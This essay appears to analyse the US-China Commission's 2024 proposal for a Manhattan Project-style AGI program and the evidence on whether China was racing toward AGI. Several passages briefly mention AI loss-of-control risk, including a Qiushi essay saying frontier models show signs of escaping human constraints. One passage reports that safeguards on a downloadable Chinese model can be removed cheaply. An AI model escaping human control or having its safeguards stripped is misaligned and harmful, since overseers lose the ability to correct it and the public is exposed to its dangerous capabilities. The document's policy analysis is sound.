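The first condition matters because a Manhattan Project would make little sense for something fifty years away, yet the Commission didn't estimate when AGI might arrive. It did give dates for quantum technology. The Defense Science Board expected quantum sensors to be useful to the military between 2024 and 2029, and a RAND physicist told the Commission that quantum computers were unlikely to break codes before 2030. The closest the AI pages come to a forecast is a remark that humanoid robots need "far more progress" before they can reason through an unexpected situation and act on it, which suggests a longer wait for AGI, if it bears on AGI at all.

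In the chapter's opening paragraph, the Commission asserted that whichever country leads in key technologies, "particularly those with first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power and reap economic benefits far into the century. It did not say which technologies have such advantages or why AGI would be one of them. To show what was at stake in AI generally, it cited a Goldman Sachs report on geopolitics and a McKinsey estimate that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. These are reasons to want a strong AI industry, but they don't show that a country arriving second would stay behind.

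The chapter's best evidence for a self-reinforcing lead concerns Nvidia. The company has been developing CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI on its chips, since 2004, and four million developers now use it. Because they know CUDA, they want Nvidia's chips, and the more chips Nvidia sells, the more people learn CUDA. But the Commission also described how Huawei got around a similar barrier in phones. After the United States cut Huawei off from the licensed version of Android in 2019, Western critics dismissed the replacement Huawei built, but five years later it ran on more than 900 million devices.

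The chapter mentions a Chinese atomic project only once, citing Project 596, the national program through which China tested its first bomb in 1964, as an early case of Chinese techno-nationalism. The Manhattan Project had given the United States a 19-year lead, but that did not keep China from becoming a nuclear power.

The value of even a real lead depends on what the leading country can do with it. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, raised this point in a reply that Obsolete added to its article. Gwern asked what the United States would do in the meantime if it built AGI a year or two before China and the Chinese government responded with a crash program. The options Gwern listed included hacking Chinese AI projects to sabotage them, threatening military strikes, selling China a license, or simply enjoying a year of fast economic growth. The Commission did not discuss any of them.

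The Commission had plenty of evidence that China wanted a leading AI industry. China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, and in 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy. But a government can want a leading AI industry without trying to build AGI, and the Commission cited nothing to show that China was trying to build it. Michael Kuiken later told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", but the chapter doesn't say this. The commissioners had also received classified briefings, so they may have known things they could not publish.

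The evidence least supports the idea that private companies are too slow. The Commission attributed the strong position of OpenAI, Google and Meta partly to their access to compute, and reported that they were building systems with tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. It found that American multinationals in high-tech industries spent $529 billion on research and development in 2021, compared with $154 billion for Chinese firms. Even adjusted for lower Chinese wages, the American companies' spending was 80 percent higher.

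The chapter presents state direction rather unfavorably. The Commission described inefficiencies inherent in China's system and quoted CSET researchers who found that most of the Chinese government's investment funds "fail to live up to their ambitions". It did not explain why an American program would do better. The chapter's best support for government help is a brief mention of a White House meeting in September 2024, where officials and companies discussed how to build data centers faster and find the energy to run them. That suggests a government role in electricity and construction, which is much narrower than a Manhattan Project.

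In its closing pages on AI, the Commission drew attention to chips, open models and rented computing power, and stressed the importance of regularly reviewing export controls. Those conclusions follow from the evidence in the chapter, but they are mostly about keeping American technology out of Chinese hands, whereas the AGI program was supposed to speed up American development. The Commission didn't argue, as it reasonably could have, that a country should invest while it is still ahead, particularly when its share of the best researchers is falling. That argument would explain why a report full of American leads begins with a call to race.

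The report does not discuss whether people could control AGI. Its box on AI safety covers diplomacy and military policy without describing the risks that diplomats were meeting to discuss. China attended the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, supported an American-led UN resolution in March 2024 and held talks with the United States in Geneva that May. The Commission called this "surface-level engagement" and complained that China would not make firm commitments to limit military AI.

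Neither the report's AI pages nor its implications mention loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A reader in a forum thread titled *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* reported searching the full report for "alignment", the usual term for making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and finding no use of the word in that sense.

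The closest passages are about nuclear weapons. An American official had urged China and Russia to promise that only humans would control these weapons, and China did not publicly respond. Tong Zhao of Carnegie China observed that Chinese policy experts also favor keeping humans "in the loop" for safety reasons. Both passages concern the risk that a government might choose to hand a decision to a machine, but with AGI as the Commission defined it, the government might also be unable to take the decision back.

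## How the commissioners argued for it

The commissioners who wanted an AGI program argued for it mostly in interviews and public remarks, since their report included almost none of the reasoning. The remarks are brief and come mainly from Michael Kuiken and Jacob Helberg. Kuiken mainly argued that the United States must not find out too late how far China has got.

### The hearing of February 2024

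Helberg and Michael Wessel co-chaired the Commission's hearing on emerging technologies on 1 February 2024, more than nine months before the report came out. The hearing transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024), lists seven commissioners. The list does not include Kuiken or Cliff Sims, who both later worked with Helberg on the AGI idea.

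In his opening statement, Helberg described AI as "a factory for intelligence" that could find a security flaw, spot tanks in a satellite image or anticipate an enemy's response. He also argued that because China has about four times as many people as the United States, it could have four times the GDP and maybe four times the military if it merely matched American productivity. "So parity means the West is losing", he said, and he wanted technology dominance to be America's "north star".

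The arithmetic is right. The United States needs roughly four times China's output per person to have an equally large economy. But output per person depends on how widely factories, farms and offices use technology, and a country can use technology it didn't invent. Helberg's example was Israel, which has a larger economy than Nigeria with less than a twentieth of the population. Israel did not achieve this by being first to one decisive invention. His argument supports staying ahead in technology generally, but it doesn't show that reaching AGI first would keep China from catching up.

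Three witnesses spoke about AI. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered the Chinese military's use of AI. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND covered AI-generated propaganda, and Ngor Luong of CSET covered investment and commercial development. None of them mentioned AGI or proposed a crash program in their opening statements, and neither subject came up when commissioners questioned the panel on military AI.

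Their recommendations were more modest:

- Stokes wanted narrow restrictions on China's military AI, well-tested American systems, international rules, talks with China about the risks, and better intelligence on Chinese capabilities.
- Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggested that social media companies label AI-generated content, that the government publish an assessment of foreign interference after the 2024 election, and that Washington explore an agreement with Beijing against AI-driven influence operations.
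- Luong asked for evidence-based assessments of Chinese technology, carefully drawn limits on American investment in Chinese military AI, and coordination with allies.

Helberg gave Stokes an opening to suggest something bigger when he asked how the United States should respond to China's embrace of military AI. Stokes said it should improve its own capabilities, slow China's most dangerous ones and help write the rules. Asked to expand on the first, Stokes talked about existing Pentagon initiatives and about training people to operate the new systems. The AGI idea did not come from these witnesses' advice, but it could easily have come from somewhere else, since the commissioners also had private briefings.

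The hearing did include an early version of the argument from surprise. In his written testimony, Stokes warned that China's secrecy "could someday lead to strategic surprise" if it made breakthroughs that nobody saw. Helberg later asked whether the Chinese military was training AI models for propaganda against Americans. Beauchamp-Mustafaga could not point to any public research that discussed this directly, but said he would not be surprised if it was happening. Stokes thought it "prudent to assume" that it was. Wessel had already gone further, saying that "if we can think of it, they have thought of it" and that they were probably putting it into practice.

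Stokes and Luong wanted to reduce this uncertainty. Stokes suggested that Congress require a section on military AI in the Pentagon's annual report on China, and Luong proposed a center outside the intelligence agencies to collect and analyze public information about Chinese technology. Kuiken instead assumed that the uncertainty would remain and asked what the government should do despite it.

### What the commissioners said in public

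On the day of the report's release, Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". He added that China was "racing towards AGI". Obsolete called the Commission's evidence for this claim "threadbare". The Reuters story, Martina and Tong's *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (2024), reports that he also identified energy infrastructure as a significant bottleneck. He suggested faster permits for data centers as one way for government and industry to work together, though the AGI recommendation doesn't mention permits.

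Helberg's historical claim is reasonable and more modest than it sounds. He spoke of the countries that first exploit a technological change, which need not be the ones that invent the technology, and his word "often" allows for exceptions.

Kuiken went further at the Commission's release event, saying that if the Chinese government got to AGI first, the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage", according to The Washington Times. In February 2025 he told Axios that he had said to his fellow commissioners that they should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and that they shouldn't count on the intelligence community to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. He argued that the government therefore had to act "with some level of decisiveness" to get the project started.

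By then DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had given Kuiken a fresh example by releasing AI models that were better than many Americans expected. In May 2025 he told an audience at CNAS that he assumed China's best work was still "behind the curtain" and that Americans should assume so "at all times". The Washington Times (2025) also reported his estimate that the program would need $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. The recommendation itself had given no figure. The top of his range is close to the cost of the original Manhattan Project, which was nearly $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion after inflation.

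Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair in 2025, was more concerned with how the government buys technology. At the same event, he said the private sector would lead but Washington had to change its acquisition strategies.

Axios asked Kuiken whether he thought people could really lose control of AGI. He replied that he would rather the US government had this capability: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said the country would have to confront them. Axios also asked Schriver whether racing to AGI called for stronger regulation. He said he didn't think the administration was "completely allergic" to rules in a field like this as things unfolded. He said he would be more worried if Americans were complacent while China surged ahead.

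### The commissioners' other positions

When Helberg spoke to Reuters, he was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a defense contractor that sells AI software. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of him, dates that job from 2023 to 2025 on its page *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). He was also a venture capital investor and an adjunct fellow at CNAS, where Stokes worked. According to the Milken Institute's *Jacob Helberg*, he served on the Commission from 2022 to 2024 and founded the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings together technology executives and members of Congress.

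Helberg then joined the Trump administration. He advised the White House Council of Economic Advisers, and the Senate confirmed him as an under secretary of state on 7 October 2025, according to the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification*. He still held the post in August 2026. Bloomberg's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025) reported that he planned to keep investments in dozens of companies, including OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril. OpenAI is one of the "leading" AI companies that the recommendation would have made eligible for federal money. His filing dates from May 2025, six months after the Commission's report, so it does not show what he owned when the commissioners voted.

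Kuiken had worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee and for Schumer, who appointed him to the Commission. ChinaTalk introduced him as being at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Kuiken thought the government should start a program, even at the risk of discovering that China was never close to AGI. Waiting and then discovering that China had got there first would, in his view, be a much worse mistake.

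He didn't put numbers on this beyond the budget, but it is easy to see how they would work. Let *p* be the chance that China reaches AGI first if the US government does nothing, *q* the chance that a program would prevent this, and *L* the loss to the United States if China wins. A program that costs *C* is worth starting if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the program costs $30 billion and losing to China would cost $10 trillion, about a third of a year's American output. Then the program is worth the money if *p* × *q* exceeds 0.3 percent. If it had a one in ten chance of making the difference, a 4 percent chance of China winning would be enough to justify it. These numbers are invented, but they show why somebody who doubts that China is ahead could still agree with Kuiken. If the disadvantage were perpetual, *L* would be larger and the required probability smaller. A false alarm would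 not waste all the money, because the country would still have the data centers.

Kuiken also had good reason not to wait for better intelligence on China. Power plants and data centers take years to build, so a warning that came when China was a year from AGI would be nearly useless. And if China hides its best work, a lack of visible progress is weak evidence that it isn't making any.

Under this reasoning, no observation would lower *p*, so officials could never learn that the program was unnecessary. A strong Chinese model would confirm that China is moving fast, and a weak one would be compatible with China having a better model in secret. The same assumption could also justify crash programs in quantum computing and biotechnology, both of which Kuiken later promoted.

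The size of *q* is also unclear. When Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the Commission had been "way ahead of the curve" on AGI, the host, Jordan Schneider, replied that "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism" had handled it without government action. Thirty billion dollars is about one percent of that. It could still matter if it bought something the companies couldn't get for themselves, but Helberg's example, faster permits, would cost the government very little.

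### What the argument needs

*C* covers only money. A fuller calculation would include any disaster that the program made more likely, such as an uncontrollable AI system or a war. If such a disaster were as bad as losing to China, an extra 0.3 percent chance of it would add an expected loss equal to the program's whole budget in the example above. The budget would then hardly matter, and the program would be a good idea only if it reduced the chance of losing by more than it raised the chance of disaster. So Kuiken's argument works if a lead in AGI lasts, if people can control what they build, and if China doesn't respond in a way that cancels the benefit.

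Kuiken asserted that the disadvantage would be perpetual but did not explain why. The best explanation available to him was the "intelligence explosion" that Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness*, in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly build better ones. A lead of a few months might then grow until nobody could close it. But espionage can shorten a lead. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by the company Gladstone AI, concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. That finding came from interviews and is hard for outsiders to check. If it is right, an American lead might not last long.

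When Axios asked about control, Kuiken answered a somewhat different question. Preferring American to Chinese ownership makes sense if the owner can direct the system, but it matters much less who built it if nobody can. The Washington Times story that quoted Kuiken on first movers also quoted Edmon Begoli, who directs an AI security center at Oak Ridge, one of the original Manhattan Project sites. He worried about a system "so good at doing what it does, it can hurt us because it's misaligned". Kuiken could have replied that somebody will build AGI anyway and that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. That argument is serious, but it requires a plan to give up some of the lead for caution, and neither he nor Schriver described one.

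China's response is the hardest problem, because it follows from Kuiken's own premise. If coming second means a perpetual disadvantage, Chinese leaders have as much reason to avoid it as American ones. Commissioner Leland Miller told ChinaTalk that if China made a major technological breakthrough, the American reaction would be "severe" and would probably lead to a more dangerous relationship. There is little reason to expect Beijing to react more calmly to an American breakthrough. Beauchamp-Mustafaga had told the Commission in February 2024 that Chinese military researchers closely watch public reports of American influence operations and treat them as proof of hostile intent. Some of them called for China to respond in kind. These researchers would almost certainly have noticed a public American program "dedicated to racing".

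Kuiken had heard the objection that the United States might set off an arms race. "You know last time I checked, there basically is one going on right now", he said at CNAS. This is a good answer if China is already going as fast as it can, since an American program could not then speed it up. But if China is not racing to AGI, an American crash program could give it a reason to start, and that mistake would cost far more than $30 billion.

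## Whether China was racing to build AGI

Jacob Helberg cited no evidence when he told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", and people who argue about the claim often have different things in mind. It could mean that:

- the Chinese government wants China to lead the world in AI;
- Chinese companies are trying to build AGI;
- the Chinese state is funding a program to build AGI;
- China is making a crash effort to build AGI before the United States does.

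Hardly anyone disputes that China wants to lead in AI. But "racing towards AGI" most naturally describes a crash effort, and only a crash effort would call for an American Manhattan Project in response. Michael Kuiken's argument about surprise required only a small chance that China was making such an effort, while Helberg stated as fact that it was.

### The missing evidence

Garrison Lovely of Obsolete asked why, if there was solid evidence that China was rushing to build AGI, the Commission had left it out of such a long report. He did not claim that China wasn't rushing to build it. Lovely had asked Helberg for comment but had received no reply when he published.

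Lovely then looked at the State Council's 2017 AI plan, the usual source for claims about Chinese ambitions. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry in 2030, which he put at about $190 billion in current money. That was a little above the data company Statista's forecast of $155 billion for the Chinese AI market that year, and below its forecast of $224 billion for the American one. The Chinese government would presumably have set a higher target if it had expected AI to surpass the best human minds by 2030.

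He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Pentagon officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. These warnings helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military buildup. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the Americans had dozens.

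Something similar happened in AI on a smaller scale. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Neither story shows that Helberg was wrong in 2024, but both are reasons to ask for evidence when a claim about a rival's secret progress comes with a request for money.

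A reader who replied to Lovely's article thought the 2017 plan was nearly irrelevant because almost everybody who follows AI had changed their expectations since then. The reader doubted that China was racing yet, and thought that if it had decided to, it had probably done so recently and in private. Lovely agreed that the plan was not the best guide to Chinese intentions, but said the Commission's failure to find any evidence of a race was itself fairly convincing.

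The reader was right about the plan, which predates ChatGPT by five years. Lovely's answer would be stronger if the Commission had searched thoroughly for evidence that China was racing to build AGI and found none. But the Commission's AI pages don't discuss whether China was doing so, and they omit published research that would have given Helberg some support.

### A phrase with two meanings

Much of the disagreement comes from the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean either artificial general intelligence in the Silicon Valley sense or general-purpose AI, a system that can do many kinds of task. The term appears throughout Chinese policy, so a reader who always translates it as "AGI" will see references to AGI where the policy may mean general-purpose AI.

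The 2017 plan already used the term, listing general AI models and theory as part of "new-generation AI." The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, infers from this that the Party has always counted AGI as part of the frontier, and calls AGI a critical objective of Chinese state planning. In the spring of 2023, the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, also called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A couple of months later, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" about Chinese intentions, an article in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, explained the phrase as the opposite of specialized AI and said the technology was at an early stage. The debate also describes an industry ministry offer of funding for the technology, which listed it alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse.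 The funded projects were to have data centers with 1,024 chips by 2025.

A government that expected AGI soon and thought it would decide the balance of power would hardly have settled for 1,024 chips. The Commission's own staff later adopted the milder translation, "general AI". *Two Loops*, a Commission paper on China's open models (Luong, 2026), defines this separately from AGI and describes it as aimed at goals such as higher manufacturing productivity. Ngor Luong testified at the Commission's February 2024 hearing and has since joined its staff.

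The milder translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng* became harder to defend in March 2026, when China published its 15th Five-Year Plan. In it, China promises to "explore pathways" to *tongyong rengong zhineng* and, in the next sentence, to promote general-purpose large models. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that because the plan lists the two separately, the first must mean AGI. She thinks the change is real but limited. The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and "explore" is a cautious verb. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change everything.

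### Companies that say they want AGI

The heads of several Chinese companies have openly said they want AGI, in statements collected by ChinaTalk. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, spoke of planning for AGI with the aim of leading the world. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said AGI was the company's ultimate goal. He defined it as AI that could perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities, and reasoned that because wages make up half of the world's GDP, AGI would create the world's largest industry.

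Robin Li of Baidu dissented, saying that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Founders in China, as in California, also have commercial reasons to talk about AGI, since doing so attracts investors and staff. But DeepSeek had no outside investors, which makes Liang's statement more credible than most.

Chinese AI companies had much smaller budgets than their American competitors. Alibaba promised $52.4 billion for cloud and AI hardware over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon and Microsoft each spent more than $75 billion in 2024. Zhipu had raised $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent, while Microsoft had put about $14 billion into OpenAI. The Skeptic in the debate says that American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips and nobody in China was. The Believer blames export controls. The Skeptic answers that China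 added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them over many small sites and left many underused. A chip shortage does not explain why companies and local governments spread their chips over so many sites.

Helberg's statement was therefore true of some Chinese companies, at least in their aims. American companies had the same aim and far more money to pursue it. A race between companies is a much weaker reason for a government program than a race between states.

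### State-backed research

The best evidence of government involvement comes from William Hannas and his colleagues at CSET, who read Chinese-language sources that few American analysts use. In one study, CSET researchers examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 to check officials' claims that scientists were working toward AGI. Most of the papers were about routine applications, but the researchers also found a significant body of work on technologies that could lead to AGI, and concluded that the claims were genuine.

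Another CSET study describes the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory under Zhu Songchun, who used to teach at UCLA. Zhu told high-level state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era program that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. He came close to asking for a Manhattan Project, but this doesn't show that the leadership agreed, and a laboratory director has obvious reasons to describe his work this way to the people who fund it. His institute also chose to study how a system might learn a great deal from little data, drawing on research into the human brain, instead of building the enormous language models that American companies favor.

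Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) went further in *Wuhan's AI Development*, writing that DeepSeek's success confirmed that China and the United States were in a race to build AGI, and that the Chinese government shared the goal. Their main evidence is two projects in Wuhan. In 2021 Huawei, a local development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" there. A second institute, led by Peking University with Zhu as chief scientist, is building a "social simulator", a model of city life with artificial agents that officials would use to plan services and monitor the population. The researchers hope that AI exposed to so much human activity, real and simulated, will develop into AGI. China's main science funding body included this kind of work in its January 2025 guide for AGI research.

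So the state does pay for research that its scientists describe as a path to AGI, but the details offer less evidence of a race. The main computing center for the Wuhan projects had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure uses the precision usual in AI training, it is roughly the peak output of 400 Nvidia H100 chips. The center also served about 300 companies. Its local clients want better factories and hospitals, and the scientists hope AGI will emerge in the process.

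Hannas, Chang and colleagues would say that chip counts are the wrong measure, because China may be taking another route to AGI. *China's Embodied AI* (2025) describes a nationwide move toward embodied AI, which means AI in robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. Qian finds the same idea among company founders, university researchers and state scientists, many of whom believe that a system has to act in the world and learn from the results before it can reach human-level intelligence. She notes that this theory suits a country with plenty of factories and too few chips, just as the American faith in scale suits a country with plenty of chips. However, robots learn slowly, and the scientists who favor this route do not expect to reach AGI in a year or two, so a country following it could be serious about AGI without racing to build it.

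### Adoption as the main policy

The Chinese government's stated goals for AI are mostly about using it. The State Council's "AI+" initiative, issued in August 2025, sets targets for bringing AI into industry, science, public services and government. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Luong describes widespread adoption as the "central organizing principle" of Chinese AI development, and contrasts it with an American bet on frontier models. In her account, China expects to lead through constant use and improvement across the economy rather than a single breakthrough. She leaves open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or was forced into it by export controls.

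Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer in 2026 that the Chinese Communist Party thinks about AI "in a very instrumental way", asking what it can do for the Party's economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Transformer also reported that the government had made no concerted move to centralize compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI on the American model would require.

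A year earlier, ChinaTalk had similarly judged that the Skeptic had the better case, particularly on government policy, because there was no national moonshot and no clear sign that senior officials expected AGI soon. The AI "megaproject" that China announced after its 2017 plan could have become the kind of state program the Believer imagines, but it spent only about $300 million on dozens of small research grants. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, but that money was for the whole AI industry, including robots, drones and new materials, and the bank is a cautious lender.

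Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made the broadest attack on claims like Helberg's in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He says that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He adds that many of the people telling it stand to gain from the investment and light regulation it helps justify. He thinks the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

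In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and regard current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step toward it. The country's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and he and Loke found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project, even after Chinese models had begun to match Western ones.

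The motives of people who promote the race story don't settle whether it is true, since a chip company can profit from a real race as easily as from an imaginary one. The evidence about policy is more persuasive, but Qian points out that Chinese laboratories may be automating AI research, which American ones consider a direct route to AGI, without using the word. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Automating research is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, so an analyst who only searches policy documents for the term could miss this work.

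By November 2026, some companies spoke more openly. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. This matters for Helberg's claim because the Commission's stricter threshold for AGI comes close to superintelligence, so a company could badly want human-level AI without pursuing what the Commission described.

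None of this public evidence shows a crash effort by the state. A secret effort is possible, since the original Manhattan Project was secret. But it would need many advanced chips, which China has trouble getting, and taking them from companies that complain about shortages would be hard to hide. China's habit of publishing its best models is also at odds with a secret sprint for a decisive lead, because it lets the United States study them. That practice could change, since House Homeland Security Committee investigators mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

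### How far ahead the United States is

Whether China wants to be first is a different question from whether it could be. The American advantages that the Commission recorded in 2024 have since shrunk in some respects and grown in others. Luong compares the two countries' spending, the computing used to train their largest models, and the performance and price of leading products:

| Measure | United States | China |
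|---|---|---|
| Capital spending on AI, 2025 | At least $350 billion (four companies) | Under $40 billion (major cloud providers) |
| Computing used for a top model, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations (Qwen3-Max) |
| Score on the Artificial Analysis index, January 2026 | 47 (GPT-5.2) | 47 (Kimi K2.5) |
| Price per million tokens, January 2026 | $4.81 (GPT-5.2) | $1.20 (Kimi K2.5) |

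The Artificial Analysis index combines several test results, and tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. By these figures, American companies spent about nine times as much as Chinese ones and used about 33 times as much computing on a single model, yet the two products in the table scored the same. The spending figure is uncertain, since Bank of America estimated Chinese spending at up to $98 billion, which would reduce the ratio to less than four to one. Luong judged that the best American models were still slightly ahead by most measures.

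Test results from 2026 are similar. Zhou Li's Chinese essay on the state of AI and its governance, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, ranked fourth out of 189 models on Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored higher than American models on one test of finding software flaws. Zhou concludes that the gap is still narrowing. But in September President Trump told reporters, "We're leading China by a lot" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

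Both descriptions are defensible, depending on the measure. A country may be months ahead in test scores but have several times as much computing power as its rival. Public rankings also omit unreleased models and tend to overstate the abilities of models whose developers prepared for the tests.

The usual estimate in Washington was that Chinese models were about six months behind American ones. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published their *Joint Investigation Report*, which gives the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. In the foreword, the committees say the six-month assumption "no longer holds in critical areas of national security", especially cybersecurity. Their example is Zhipu's newest model. In September, an American developer found that the model could build complete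 cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

Five months is not much less than six. The committees' stronger point is that Zhipu published its model for anyone to download, and that a user can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A short lead gives little protection when the second country releases the dangerous capability to everyone. This is a serious problem, but an American program to reach AGI first would not solve it.

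The committees also argue that much of China's apparent progress comes from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The House report describes developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

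Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the narrowing distillation explains. If the American official is right, the accusation counts against Helberg's claim. Distillation helps a developer catch up cheaply, but somebody else has to build the better model first. A country that relied on it could follow the United States closely but would have no obvious way to overtake it. The committees describe the competition in much the same way, with America "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing uses what it has taken to close the gap and then to win customers around the world. A fast follower can still greatly reduce a leader's advantage, as the Soviet Union did when it tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

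### Chinese warnings about loss of control

In November 2026, an essay on global AI governance in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, made it harder to hold the view that Beijing sees AI only as an economic tool. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

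In September, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that worried researchers at Anthropic. In October, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) noted that Beijing had released an AI safety framework that warned of a "self-accelerating trend".

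This evidence supports both sides. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate had pointed out that nobody fears extinction from a technology they consider ordinary. If Party theorists now write about an intelligence explosion, some people near the top of the system probably take very powerful AI seriously, and Sheehan's description of the Party's instrumental view may be going out of date. But a leadership that worries about losing control also has a reason to be careful.

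The essay is limited evidence of whether China was racing to build AGI. It may express the journal's view rather than a decision by the leadership, and Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan wants room for industrial experiments, firm safety limits and human control of AI at all times. The essay also complains about unnamed countries that treat AI as a security matter, impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. A government that wants those controls lifted has a reason to warn of a shared danger, though the warning may also be sincere.

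### Whether the proposal could start a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the Commission's recommendation as part of an American narrative that a race is already under way. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. Lovely's critic shared this worry, writing that China might well start racing in response to an American push. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, had also doubted that the two countries were in such a race.

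The mechanism is plausible, but there is very little evidence that the recommendation itself had this effect. Public reactions from Chinese officials to the proposal are hard to find. In early 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier who oversees science policy, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" (quoted in ChinaTalk), but he was talking about AI development in general. The Qiushi essay criticizes American export controls and does not mention an American AGI project.

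The clearest Chinese reaction to American race language was to a different document, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which described the United States as racing for global dominance in AI. The plan was published while Chinese and foreign experts were meeting at a conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, attended and told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, but it suggests that American rhetoric could have an effect without any order from Beijing to race, by weakening the Chinese officials and scientists who favor caution.

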